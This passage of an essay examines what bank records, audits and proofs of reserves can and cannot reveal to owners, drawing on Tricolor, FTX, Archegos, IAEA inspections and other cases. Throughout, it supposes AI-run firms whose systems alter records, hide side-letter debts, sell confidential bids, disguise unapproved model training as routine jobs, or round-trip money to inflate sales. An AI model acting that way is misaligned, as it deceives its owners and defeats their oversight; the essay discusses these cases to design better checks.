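A lender could not have calculated the $1.57 from its own list of loans without the other lenders' lists or Tricolor's records. The indictment quotes a recorded call from August 2025, after lenders had begun asking about the collateral. On the call, the founder, Daniel Chu, proposed blaming the discrepancies on loan deferments. He allegedly worried that a lender might send an auditor who would say "pull this up on your screen", and the finance chief agreed that this would be bad.

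Checking the borrower's live records threatened the executives because they had prepared their story for the lenders' reports but not for the underlying system. This check would be weaker against an AI-run lender whose AI system could alter the underlying records as easily as the reports.

Investors who bought securities backed by Tricolor's loans had a similar problem. In August 2026 the SEC sued Chu and two other former executives for allegedly pledging hundreds of millions of dollars of the same loans to several securities offerings and lenders, according to its *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026). Tricolor allegedly told investors that the loans were free of other claims. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Securities Enforcement Roundup August 2026* (2026), two of the executives allegedly hid the double pledging with false servicing reports, which show investors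 whether borrowers are paying. Investors were still owed more than $945 million of principal on these securities when Tricolor went bankrupt.

Three of the four executives in the criminal case have pleaded guilty. The finance chief, Jerome Kollar, and a finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, entered their pleas in December 2025. The former operating chief, David Goodgame, pleaded guilty on June 24, 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Former Tricolor COO Pleads Guilty to Fraud Charges*. Chu pleaded not guilty, and Bloomberg Law's *Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges* (2026) reported that the court set his trial for October 19, 2026. In August a judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge, that he ran a continuing criminal enterprise, according to Law360's *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count*. The ruling allows the charge to go to trial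 without deciding whether he is guilty.

### Cash that belongs to someone else

Cash in a bank seems simpler than invoices, but the name on the account can mislead here too.

Corporate groups often have their bank sweep the money in each subsidiary's account into the parent company's account every evening, so that the group doesn't borrow in one place while cash sits idle in another. Suppose the purchasing company from the example has a parent, and the bank has swept the company's $6 million into the parent's account. The company now has an empty account and a $6 million claim on its parent, which is worth that much only if the parent can pay.

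The bank's records may still show $6 million beside the company's name, as the amount it has contributed to the pool. A bank replying carefully to an auditor would say that the account holds nothing because the $6 million has been swept to the parent. Reporting the $6 million without mentioning the sweep would be misleading, much as the processor's ledger entry for Tether was. It would be better to ask the bank how much the company could pay an outside supplier today, using only its own money and without anyone else's consent.

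A company's account can also hold money that belongs to its customers. A payments firm, for example, might keep the money of 1,000 customers in one bank account. The bank knows the total, and the firm's ledger lists each customer's share. If the bank confirms $9.2 million and the ledger adds up to $10 million, comparing the two shows that $800,000 is missing, but the bank can't tell which customers' money it was.

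If the firm deletes $800,000 of customer balances from the ledger, the totals will match, and an auditor who compares only the totals will find nothing wrong. The affected customers might notice if they check their balances. If the firm loses the whole ledger, the bank can still confirm the $9.2 million, but nobody can use that confirmation to work out who should get it.

In an AI-run payments firm, the AI system would normally keep this ledger. The bank could hold a daily copy that the firm can't change, and customers could get statements from that copy. The firm could then no longer rewrite entries without leaving a trace, though the copy wouldn't prove that the original entries were right.

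### The pledged bonds in history B

In history B, the purchasing company has pledged its $4 million of government bonds as security for another firm's debt. If that firm doesn't pay, the creditor can take the bonds, and the principals may be left with $6 million of the $10 million in the balance record. They might first learn of the pledge when the transaction record shows the bonds leaving the account.

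A defender of custody can fairly reply that nobody should expect a balance record to do this job alone. An auditor who confirms the cash can ask the bank about pledges in the same letter, and anyone can search the lien register. How well this works depends on how the company made the pledge:

| How the company pledged the bonds | Does the bank know? | Would a lien search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control agreement with the bank | Yes | Only if the creditor also filed a notice |
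| Pledge to the bank itself | Yes | Only if the bank also filed a notice |
| Filed notice, with no word to the bank | Probably not | Yes, under the company's correct name |
| Control held through another lender | It may know only the other lender | Only if the creditor also filed a notice |
| Private contract, with no notice to anyone | No | No |

For bonds, asking the bank and searching the register make up fairly well for each other's gaps. They work less well together for the $6 million of cash, because under the UCC a creditor that takes a bank deposit as its original collateral generally has to get control of it, and a filing isn't enough. An empty register is therefore weak evidence that nobody has a claim on the cash, and principals have to ask the bank.

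Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has pledged the bonds. The balance record leaves that chance at 10%, since the bonds are in the account whether or not they are pledged. If the bank reports no pledge and the register has none, and these two checks together would catch 85% of pledges, the chance falls to about 1.6%. But a company that wants to hide a pledge will choose a form that the checks miss. If they catch only 40% of deliberately hidden pledges, the chance falls only to about 6%. These figures are again illustrative, but the two checks are clearly better at finding forgotten pledges than deliberately hidden ones.

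Some claims do not show up in either check. A private contract can bind the company even if the creditor never files it. The company can also sign a pledge the day after the search, or grant one that the creditor registers only in another country. A sister company may have pledged the same goods under its own name, as prosecutors allege happened at First Brands. If the company got the bonds by fraud, its victims may also have a claim to them that does not come from any loan agreement.

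The law gives creditors a good reason not to keep a pledge private. If the company goes bankrupt, a creditor that neither filed a notice nor took control will usually lose its priority and may have to share what is left with the unsecured creditors. An ordinary bank lending $4 million is unlikely to take that risk. A creditor that does take it probably has some other reason to trust the company or want secrecy. It might be a sister company, or a supplier that got the pledge as part of a deal neither side wanted the owners to see.

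## Can custody reveal debts and side agreements?

Unlike a pledge, an ordinary debt isn't attached to anything the custodian holds, so the custodian usually has no reason to know about it.

Principals usually want to know an organization's net worth, which is what it owns minus what it owes. A custodian can report part or all of what the organization owns, but it can't see what the organization owes. The bank sends the same balance record in histories A and C, even though the purchasing company is worth $10 million in A, where it owes nothing, and $7 million in C, where it owes $3 million under a side letter.

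The bank's letter is equally likely with or without a hidden debt, so a principal who put the chance of one at 10% before opening the letter should still put it at 10% afterwards. Checking more often doesn't help, because the purchasing company's $10 million is there every day. Surprise checks on random days would have been useful against Tether, which was short of cash on most days.

The balance record does limit how good the news can be. If the company keeps everything it owns at this bank, it can't be worth more than $10 million. There is no matching limit in the other direction, since it could owe $3 million or $30 million. (The owners of a limited company normally lose no more than they put in, but partners in an ordinary partnership don't have that protection.)

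### How the company could come to owe $3 million

Suppose the company's AI purchasing agent has instructions to cut costs, and a supplier wants $9 million for a year's supply of pumps. The company signs a contract for $6 million and promises in a side letter to pay the other $3 million in March. The ledger lists the pumps at $6 million, and the owners read in their annual letter that the agent saved them a third of the price.

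The bank pays $6 million against a genuine invoice for $6 million. On December 31 the account holds $3 million more than it would if the company had paid the full price. The debt's only effect on the account so far is that the unpaid $3 million is still there, which makes the balance look healthier.

A side agreement can go unrecorded without anyone intending deceit. An agent that negotiates with hundreds of suppliers might write in one message that the company will make up the difference in the spring. If the supplier accepts and the promise never reaches the ledger, the accounts are as wrong as if someone had hidden it deliberately. Whether the promise is binding would depend on contract law and the agent's authority, but the supplier would have a case.

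### When a debt leaves a trace at the bank

Some debts show up in a custodian's records because borrowed cash arrives as a deposit. The balance may still look normal. If a company loses $3 million and borrows $3 million to replace it, its balance is the same as if it had done neither, but its transaction record will include a $3 million deposit from a lender.

Interest payments can also reveal a loan. At 8% a year, a $3 million loan costs $20,000 a month in interest, and a reader of the transaction record can easily spot the same sum going to the same finance company every month. If the custodian is the lender, it has the loan on its own books and can report it to an auditor who asks.

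The side letter leaves none of these traces before March. No cash came in, the company pays no interest, and the bank isn't a party to the deal. When the $3 million goes out, it goes to a supplier the company pays regularly. A reader would have to ask for the invoice to discover that none matches the payment.

Reading the transaction record is still worthwhile. If one in three hidden debts left a trace that a careful reader would recognize, finding no such trace would lower the estimated chance of a hidden debt from 10% to about 7%.

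### How auditors search for missing debts

Companies mostly want to look richer than they are, so auditors expect them to exaggerate their assets and leave out their debts. The usual rule, according to Masomo Msingi's study notes for accounting students, is to test mainly assets and expenses for overstatement, and liabilities and income for understatement.

The rule depends on double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction has two equal entries, a debit and a credit. An error in one entry therefore comes with an error in another. If the purchasing company leaves out a $3 million debt to its supplier, it also leaves out $3 million of the cost of pumps. An auditor who finds the missing debt has also found the missing cost and doesn't need to test for it separately.

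Testing the recorded payables (the amounts a company lists as owing to suppliers) "would not be relevant" to finding understated ones, according to the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2025), the standard on audit evidence from the United Kingdom's audit regulator. The auditor has to start from other documents. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill calls this the search for unrecorded liabilities. The FRC suggests several places to look, and they would do unevenly well against the side letter:

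| Where the auditor looks | What would reveal a missing debt | Would it reveal the $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments made after the reporting date | A January payment for something that arrived in December | Only if the auditor is still looking in March |
| Unpaid invoices | A bill for an earlier delivery that isn't in the ledger | No, because the supplier hasn't sent a bill for it |
| Suppliers' own statements | A debt on the supplier's statement but not in the company's ledger | Yes, if the supplier recorded it openly |
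| Receiving reports with no matching invoice | Goods that arrived without anyone recording a bill | No, because the pumps match the $6 million invoice |
| A letter asking the supplier about the terms | A mention of the side letter | Yes, if the supplier answers honestly |

The letter is the most direct of these. The FRC notes that auditors can write to an outside party to confirm the terms of an agreement, including any changes, and to get evidence that no side agreement exists. The wording of the letter matters, as it does for cash. A supplier that has been promised a future payment could truthfully confirm that it has no unpaid invoices. It would be harder for the supplier to mislead an auditor who asked about any promise of future payment outside the signed contract.

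The auditor also has to write to the right suppliers. Picking those with the largest recorded balances would miss the pump supplier, whose recorded balance is zero. aCOWtancy's *Payables*, another set of study notes, therefore tells students to "definitely choose nil and negative balances". The auditor can also pick the suppliers that received the most money during the year. This is one way a custodian can help with completeness, because its transaction record lists payees and the company can't edit it. The pump supplier will be on that list, even though the debt won't be.

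Asking the company is much weaker. Under both FRC and PCAOB standards, inquiry alone is not enough evidence. An AI system that had hidden the letter or lost track of it would presumably deny that it existed.

Even the supplier may not disclose the arrangement, since it got a $9 million order from it and may hope for another next year. Outside confirmation works best when silence would harm the outsider, but a party to a secret deal may have more to lose by revealing it.

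### FTX and Alameda

A creditor is also an unreliable source of information about a debt if the debtor controls the creditor. Sam Bankman-Fried founded both FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that borrowed from it. FTX told customers that it held their assets in "custody" and kept them separate from its own, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 8638-22*. No independent party controlled FTX's managers' access to those assets. Bankman-Fried had FTX's code altered to let Alameda withdraw practically unlimited amounts of cryptocurrency, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

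FTX collapsed in November 2022. The following March its new managers published a preliminary comparison of what the main exchange owed and what it had, which Gizmodo reported:

| FTX.com, preliminary figures from March 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers' account balances | $11.2 billion |
| Customer assets the new managers could find | just under $2.2 billion |
| The part of those assets that was easy to sell | $694 million |
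| Net borrowing by Alameda | $9.3 billion |

FTX.com held $2.2 billion against the $11.2 billion in customers' accounts, or about 20 cents for each dollar. A custodian could have counted the $2.2 billion accurately, but that count would not have revealed the shortfall, because the $11.2 billion figure had to come from FTX's customer ledger.

The debts were hard to count even for people with full access to the books. John Ray (2022), who took over as chief executive in the bankruptcy, testified to Congress that the group had no audited or reliable financial statements. In a second report in June 2023, the new managers said the exchange owed customers about $8.7 billion, according to The Block, though this may not measure quite the same thing as the March figure.

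A lender could have verified assets held by Alameda without learning of its debt to FTX, which was in FTX's records. By mid-2022 this debt was around $8 billion, according to the CFTC complaint described in The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda liabilities, CFTC says* (2022). The complaint alleges that Bankman-Fried had executives move the debt to an Alameda account that did not carry the firm's name. In FTX's ledger, the account appeared as "FTX fiat old".

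If a careful lender had asked FTX for a list of Alameda's accounts, the $8 billion might not have been on it. Auditors normally check whether a custodian is independent of the company, and they have the same reason to check whether a creditor is independent of it.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and called the evidence "robust" (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, Associated Press). The sentencing judge had put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

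### Archegos and the banks that each saw one part

FTX's customers could each look up their own balance but not the total of all customers' balances. Some of the world's largest banks had a similarly limited view of Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang.

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps, in which a bank pays its client any gain in a share's price and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself and records them on its own books. The client puts down a deposit, called margin, worth only a fraction of the shares' value.

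US prosecutors said Archegos had positions worth more than $160 billion by March 2021, supported by about $36 billion of its own capital. Each bank knew the size of its own swaps with Archegos but not how much Archegos had bet on the same few companies through other banks. Archegos misled the banks when they asked, and a jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in 2024.

A smaller example shows why the total matters. A client with $10 million puts down $2 million at each of five banks, and each bank gives it a $10 million swap on the same share. Each bank sees only a $10 million position and may assume the client has another $8 million in reserve, but the client has $50 million in positions and no reserve. If the share falls by 20%, the client has lost everything. If it falls by 30%, the client owes $15 million and the banks together are $5 million short. They may then all try to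 sell the same shares at once and drive the price down further.

Something like this happened to Archegos in late March 2021. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. The banks would have found the problem if they had compared their lists, and the lenders with duplicate collateral at First Brands could have found theirs the same way. But banks don't normally share details of their clients' trades.

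A swap is also easier to overlook than an ordinary debt, because on the day of a check the client may owe nothing on it or even be in profit. An honest list of everything an organization owes on December 31 could therefore leave out its largest risk. Principals of an organization that trades in swaps need to know what it would owe if prices moved, as well as what it owes today.

### Proof of reserves and proof of liabilities

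The simplest kind of proof-of-reserves report provides evidence only about an exchange's assets. The exchange publishes the addresses that hold its cryptocurrency, and anyone can look up the amounts.

In March 2023 staff at the US audit regulator published a warning, the PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023). It points out that the work behind these reports probably doesn't cover the exchange's liabilities, or whether it borrowed the assets to pass the check. In one common kind of engagement, the exchange's own managers choose the procedures. The staff concluded that the reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance". (This was the view of the regulator's Office of the Investor Advocate and not a rule of its board.)

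A proof of liabilities deals with part of the first complaint, because it lets each customer check that the exchange has counted what it owes them. The classic version uses a Merkle sum tree, which depends on hashes. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and nobody can in practice find different data with the same code. For an exchange that owes Ana 40, Ben 25, Carla 20 and Dev 15, it works like this:

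1. The exchange makes an entry for each customer, with the balance and a hash.
2. It joins the entries in pairs. Ana and Ben's pair has a sum of 65, and Carla and Dev's has a sum of 35. Each pair gets a new hash computed from the entries below it.
3. It joins the two pairs at the top of the tree, with a total of 100 and a final hash, and publishes both.
4. To check his balance, Dev asks for Carla's entry and for the sum and hash of the other pair. He adds 15 and 20 to get 35, adds 65 to get 100, and recomputes the hashes along the way. If his results match the published ones, the total includes his 15.

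Dev doesn't need to see the whole ledger, but he does learn Carla's balance. In a larger tree, he would mostly see the combined balances of large groups. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes several newer designs that hide these amounts.

Now suppose the exchange has only 90 in reserve. If it leaves Dev out, the published total is 85 and the exchange appears to have more than enough. Ana, Ben and Carla can check their balances and find nothing wrong. Only Dev can dispute the total, because only he knows that the exchange owes him 15.

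If the design allows negative entries, an organization can shrink the total without leaving out any customers. A false account with a balance of −30 would bring an honest total of 100 down to 70. Alameda's negative balance at FTX could have had this effect on a carelessly computed total. Newer designs rule out negative entries.

A bank loan of 30 doesn't appear in the tree, since the bank isn't a customer. An exchange that has reserves of 110 and owes customers 100 could publish an accurate tree and report that it holds 110% of what it owes them. Counting the loan, it owes 130 and is 20 short. If the bank and the customers rank equally in a bankruptcy, each gets about 85 cents on the dollar. Chainlink's *Exploring Proof of Solvency and Liability Verification Systems*, a blog post from a company that sells data services to crypto firms, acknowledges that a proof of liabilities doesn't prove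 that an exchange has no other liabilities, or settle who gets paid first if it fails.

### How likely is someone to notice an omission?

Most customers will never check. If each customer checks with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the exchange leaves out *k* customers, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. If 5% of customers check and 50 are left out, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

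The 5% figure may be far too high. With the usual tools, a customer has to run a cryptographic script, and Kim and colleagues assume that between 0.01% and 0.1% do so. At those rates, if an exchange with 10 million customers leaves out 100 of them, the chance that anyone notices is between 1% and 10%.

One proposal would make checking easier. The exchange would split each balance into standard pieces, so that 3.12 bitcoin becomes three pieces of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01, and publish each piece under a code that only the customer can connect with the account. Customers could look for their own codes, and anyone could add up the pieces. For 10 million customers, the file would be about 5 gigabytes and take under ten minutes to download and recheck.

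Kim and colleagues assume that 0.5% to 5% of customers would check such a list, which gives a 39% to 99% chance that at least one would notice the same omission. The whole improvement comes from that assumption, and they did not measure how many people check under either system.

The formula also doesn't account for how much money each dropped customer holds. An exchange that wants to hide $10 million would probably get caught if it dropped 50 customers with $200,000 each. If it dropped one customer with $10 million, the chance of getting caught would be only 5% at the same rate of checking. Someone with $10 million at an exchange is more likely to check than most people, but the exchange could talk to that customer first.

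Mohamed and Karame describe how such a deal might work. Shortly before the proof, Dev agrees to let the exchange record his balance as zero and promises not to check. In return, the exchange lets him withdraw before other customers and perhaps pays him something extra. He takes little risk, because he can still check later, complain that his balance is missing, and pass for a victim. In existing systems, nobody else can tell anything is wrong. This side agreement gets past the proof, as the pump supplier's letter gets past an auditor, because the only outsider who knows about the debt has agreed not to mention it.

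One proposal is to have customers sign every change to their balance. Dev would then have to sign the removal of his 15, and couldn't claim afterwards that the exchange had dropped him without his knowledge. That makes the deal riskier for him, but he could still accept a private promise of repayment if he trusted the exchange to honour it.

Large exchanges already publish proofs of this general kind. Mohamed and Karame list Binance, Kraken, OKX and Gate.io, and describe the Binance design as the model for the others. That design combines an ordinary tree of balances with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the balances add up to the stated total without revealing any of them. Producing the proof takes a lot of computing, reportedly about a minute for every 700 customers on a machine with 32 processor cores.

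Exchanges have typically left long gaps, such as a month, between proofs, which makes it easy to borrow assets for each one. More frequent proofs would make this harder, but in current systems they would also require customers to check more often.

These proofs are better evidence than a list of assets because they give many creditors a way to object. Even so, SEC staff treat it as a red flag when a company presents a proof-of-reserves report as equal to an audit.

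The purchasing company could likewise publish a tree of what it owes each supplier. If the only record of a $3 million debt were a forgotten message from the purchasing agent, the supplier would find the debt missing from the tree and complain. A supplier that had signed a secret letter would probably not report the omission. The tree would therefore work well against a careless AI system, but much less well against one that was hiding debts with the supplier's help.

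### Iraq's undeclared nuclear program

Nuclear inspectors found that confirming a country's declared uranium exists does not show that the declaration is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have renounced nuclear weapons don't use their nuclear material to make them. Before 1991, its inspectors mainly counted and measured the material each country declared, at the locations the country listed.

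Iraq declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited regularly and found the fuel where Iraq said it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb at places it had not declared, including buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA learned how large the program was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

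Inspectors would not have found the program by counting the declared fuel more carefully. They needed reasons to look elsewhere and the power to do so. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to provide both. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. They also compare a country's declaration with satellite images and trade data, as an auditor compares a ledger with suppliers' statements.

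The IAEA's yearly conclusions about a country depend on how far its inspectors could search. If the country has a standard safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes at most that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It concludes that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use only if both agreements are in force and a broader evaluation has found no indication of undeclared material or activities.

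## Does custody show how money was obtained and what it was spent for?

An organization could list all its assets and debts correctly and still have made its money in a way its principals had forbidden, or spent it on something they never wanted. The custodian sees the money arrive and leave, but it has little duty to ask what a payment is for and often no right to refuse one.

### What a bank checks before it pays

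A bank that receives a payment order checks that the account has enough money, that the order is clear, and that it comes from the customer or someone the customer has authorized. If all three conditions are met, the bank generally has to pay.

In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to work for the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move their savings into "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice and ordered payments totalling £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each payment to check that she wanted to go ahead, and she said she did. The couple lost the money, and she sued the bank, arguing that it shouldn't have paid because it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her.

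The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (Leggatt, 2023) that a bank must promptly carry out a payment its customer has authorized, and that the "wisdom or risks" of the payment are not the bank's concern. Leggatt's judgment quotes an 1852 ruling that a banker is not to ask what money a customer pays in or why the customer takes money out.

Banks must watch for crime. A British bank commits an offence if it makes a transfer that it suspects would help someone use criminal property, unless it first gets official authorization. But a company can break its owners' rules without breaking any law. And a bank may be in the wrong if it refuses to pay, even when its worry is reasonable. A New Zealand bank refused an order because it believed the payment would assist a breach of trust. It lost in court because there was no evidence of actual wrongdoing.

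The rule has a good defence. Banks handle too many payments to look into the reasons for each, and a bank that blocked purchases it thought unwise would in effect be managing its customers' businesses. Customers who want more protection can bargain for it. Leggatt notes that a bank could agree by contract to refuse an order if it believes someone has tricked the customer into giving it.

Without such a term, the rule also applies when the customer's agent is tricked. If an AI purchasing agent accepts a fake invoice and orders the payment, the bank has a valid order. A 2023 British law provides for banks to reimburse some victims of this kind of fraud, but the scheme planned under it covered only consumers, charities and very small businesses.

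### When the bank has to ask questions

The bank must, however, make inquiries before it pays if a reasonable banker would see grounds to suspect that the agent is robbing the customer. Leggatt reasons that a company that lets its treasurer give payment orders has not authorized the treasurer to steal from it, so an order the treasurer gives to steal money isn't the company's order.

In the leading example, the suspect, Maan Al Sanea, had complete control of the customer, Singularis, a company that managed his personal assets. He was its sole shareholder, chairman, president and treasurer, and only he could sign for its accounts. Its six other directors had no influence. In June 2009 the investment bank Daiwa held $204 million for Singularis, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019). Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Singularis Holdings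 Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2019) adds that the money was in a segregated client account, which means Daiwa kept it apart from its own.

Al Sanea then ordered Daiwa to pay the money out. Daiwa made eight payments between June 12 and July 27, 2009, according to Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019). The money went to other businesses he controlled, and Singularis could no longer pay its creditors. The trial judge found that any reasonable banker would have seen obvious signs of fraud. She held Daiwa liable but reduced the damages by 25% because Singularis was partly at fault, which left about $153 million. The Supreme Court upheld her order in October 2019.

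The Singularis decision gives principals limited help because the bank owes its duty to its customer, which is the company. In 2022 the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some British territories, held that a bank owed no such duty to the people who ultimately owned the money in a customer's account. The owners of the purchasing company would therefore depend on the company to sue its bank. Liquidators sued on behalf of Singularis, but only after it had collapsed.

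The exception also requires dishonesty. If an AI system misreads its owners' instructions and spends $2 million on something they don't want, it isn't stealing. Its orders would look like any others, so a bank would have no reason to ask about them.

### One payment with three possible purposes

If the purchasing company paid a computing supplier $400,000 in March, its balance on December 31 is $400,000 lower than it would have been, but the balance record does not show the payment.

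The transaction record is much better because it names the supplier. Principals can look up who owns the supplier and consider whether they would expect the company to buy anything from it. If they approved a computing budget of $100,000, they have reason to question a payment of $400,000. They would also have reason to question a payment of any size to a casino.

If the principals expected about $400,000 of computing, the record won't take them much further:

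| What the company used the computing for | What the bank's record shows | What the supplier's usage log would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Running its ordering system, as the owners approved | $400,000 to the supplier | Steady use all year, from the company's own account |
| Training a new AI model that the owners never asked for | $400,000 to the supplier | Thousands of processors in use for two weeks |
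| Running another firm's software as a favour | $400,000 to the supplier | Users and data belonging to the other firm |

An invoice might list "computing services" in all three cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them. Matching the payment to an order and a delivery wouldn't either, because the company received the computing it paid for each time. The usage log does distinguish them, and the principals should get it directly from the supplier, as an auditor gets a confirmation directly from a bank.

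The log records which account used which machines and for how long, but the customer usually names each job. A system could hide a training run by calling it "inventory forecast" and spreading it over the year. Someone would have to look at the software itself to find that out.

### History D in figures

In history D, the purchasing company earned $2 million by forbidden means and spent $2 million on something its principals never wanted. Suppose suppliers send it sealed bids, which the owners have told it to keep secret. The AI system sells the bids to rival suppliers for $2 million in total, and the buyers label their payments "market research". The system then makes five payments of $400,000 to the computing supplier to train a model that predicts metal prices.

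| | History A | History D |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on January 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Ordinary income | $30 million | $30 million |
| Ordinary costs | −$30 million | −$30 million |
| Sale of secret bids | $0 | $2 million |
| Unwanted computing | $0 | −$2 million |
| Balance on December 31 | $10 million | $10 million |

The closing balance is the opening balance plus what came in, minus what went out, so the owners can learn from it only the difference between the two flows. The closing balance would be the same if the company had sold $8 million of bids and spent $8 million on the model.

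If the company had sold the bids and spent nothing on the model, the balance would be $12 million. The owners would probably think this was a good year and might give the AI system more freedom. A balance record doesn't show whether the income came from something they would be ashamed of.

The transaction record would show $32 million coming in where the owners may have expected $30 million, a gap of about 7% that good trading could easily explain. Someone who checked each deposit might wonder why a purchasing company was selling market research to the firms that bid for its contracts. The firms that bought the leaked bids know why, but they have every reason to keep quiet. The suppliers whose bids leaked are more promising witnesses, since they may notice that they keep losing by very small margins.

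History D may also contain a hidden debt. If those suppliers learn what happened, they could sue, and the company might then be worth less than the $10 million in its account. Nobody could have found this debt by writing to creditors on December 31, because the creditors didn't yet know they had a claim.

### Real purchases at bad prices

A payment can go to an acceptable supplier for an acceptable purpose and still take money from the principals if the price is too high. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) defines tunneling as the transfer of assets and profits out of a firm to benefit its controlling shareholders.

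Suppose a man owns 60% of a manufacturer and all of a warehouse. The manufacturer pays the warehouse $1 million a year for storage worth $700,000. Leaving tax aside, he gains $300,000 through the warehouse and loses 60% of that, or $180,000, through the manufacturer. His net gain is $120,000, at the other shareholders' expense. In general, if he owns a share *s* of the company that overpays by *X*, he gains (1 − *s*)*X*. With a 10% stake and the same control, he would gain $270,000, so his incentive to have the manufacturer overpay grows as his stake shrinks.

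Every document in this case is genuine. The warehouse stores the goods, sends an invoice and receives the money. An auditor who visits will find the goods there. The transaction record names the warehouse, so the other shareholders can find out who owns it, but they would need quotes from other warehouses to learn that the price is too high. A controlling shareholder can also tunnel by buying something from the company too cheaply, and then the bank sees only a small deposit.

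We also can't count on the bank to refuse such a payment as unlawful. Courts judge these deals by the duty of care, which requires directors to take reasonable care in their decisions, and the duty of loyalty, which forbids them to profit at the company's expense. Johnson and colleagues use cases from France, Belgium and Italy to explain how the law there accommodates some tunneling. The NBER's *Tunneling Directs Profits to Controlling Shareholders* reports their finding that the practice extends to developed countries with solid legal systems.

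In an AI-run company, the party that gains from a transaction might not be a shareholder. For example, the company might buy computing from the firm that developed its AI model, at a price the model negotiated. The owners would have good reason to compare that price with other suppliers' prices, whether or not the model meant to favour its developer.

### Money that comes back as sales

Round-tripping makes an organization's own money return to it as sales. It might work like this:

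1. A company pays $1 million to a consultancy for software.
2. The consultancy keeps $50,000 and passes $950,000 to a third firm.
3. The third firm spends the $950,000 on the company's products, which it doesn't need or never receives.

The company now has $950,000 of new sales and $50,000 less cash. If it records the software as an asset that will last for years, it can also report up to $950,000 of extra profit, because little of the $1 million counts as an expense yet. Repeating the exchange every month for a year would produce $11.4 million of sales for $600,000 in cash.

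The company's bank would confirm the payment to the consultancy and the deposit from the customer, since both happened. But unless all three firms kept accounts there, the bank would probably not see the transfer between the consultancy and the customer, which is the only step connecting the payment to the deposit. Someone reading the transaction record could look for deposits that follow payments of similar size by a few days, but a company can avoid that pattern by splitting the sums or waiting longer.

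Sales from a round trip are weak evidence that customers want a product. This matters for any AI system whose owners judge it by its sales, because a round trip is a cheap way to raise them. The figures in history D would fit a round trip too. The $2 million received for "market research" could be the same $2 million spent on computing, returned through somebody else's account.

### $8.8 billion for Iraqi ministries

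Governments face the same problem when they hand money to other bodies to spend. The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the US-led body that governed Iraq until June 28, 2004, managed a fund of Iraqi money. A United Nations resolution required it to use the fund openly and for the benefit of Iraqis, for example on humanitarian needs and reconstruction. Between October 2003 and June 2004, the CPA paid about $8.8 billion to Iraqi ministries through the national budget and published the total each ministry received.

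*Oversight of Funds Provided to Iraqi Ministries through the National Budget Process* (2005), an audit by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, examined whether the CPA had adequate controls over this money. It found "no assurance" that the ministries had used the money for the purposes the UN required.

The auditors tested ten payments, each between about $120 million and $900 million. None came with a spending plan or similar document to support the amount. Two payments, totalling about $616 million, had no disbursement vouchers, and one of about $120 million was a mistake caused by a misunderstanding between two CPA offices. The CPA had also hired a firm for $1.4 million to review its controls, but the firm's staff weren't certified accountants and mostly did bookkeeping instead.

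Payroll was one expense that could be checked against what it bought. The CPA was paying the salaries of about 74,000 guards. At one ministry, CPA staff could validate only 602 of the 8,206 guards on the payroll, or about 7%. At a single site under another ministry, they could validate 642 of 1,471. When staff proposed that ministries certify their payrolls before receiving the money, finance officials replied that they would rather overpay than risk violence by not paying people.

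The audit shows that the CPA could not tell whether the other 7,604 guards were real. It doesn't show that they were invented or that anyone stole $8.8 billion. Some of the guards may have existed without leaving usable records.

Paul Bremer, who ran the CPA, rejected the findings. He said the auditors ignored the war, the looted records, and the policy of handing responsibility to Iraqis as fast as possible. He argued that more than a million families depended on government salaries and that it would have been dangerous to stop paying armed young men. In a reply quoted by The Washington Times (2005), he complained that the auditors expected Western standards of bookkeeping at once "in the midst of a war". A Pentagon spokesman said the department disagreed with the findings. SIGIR answered that the chaos had made controls more necessary, and that six months had been long enough to check the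 payrolls.

Bremer may well have been right to pay the guards, but that wouldn't show Iraqis what they got for the money.

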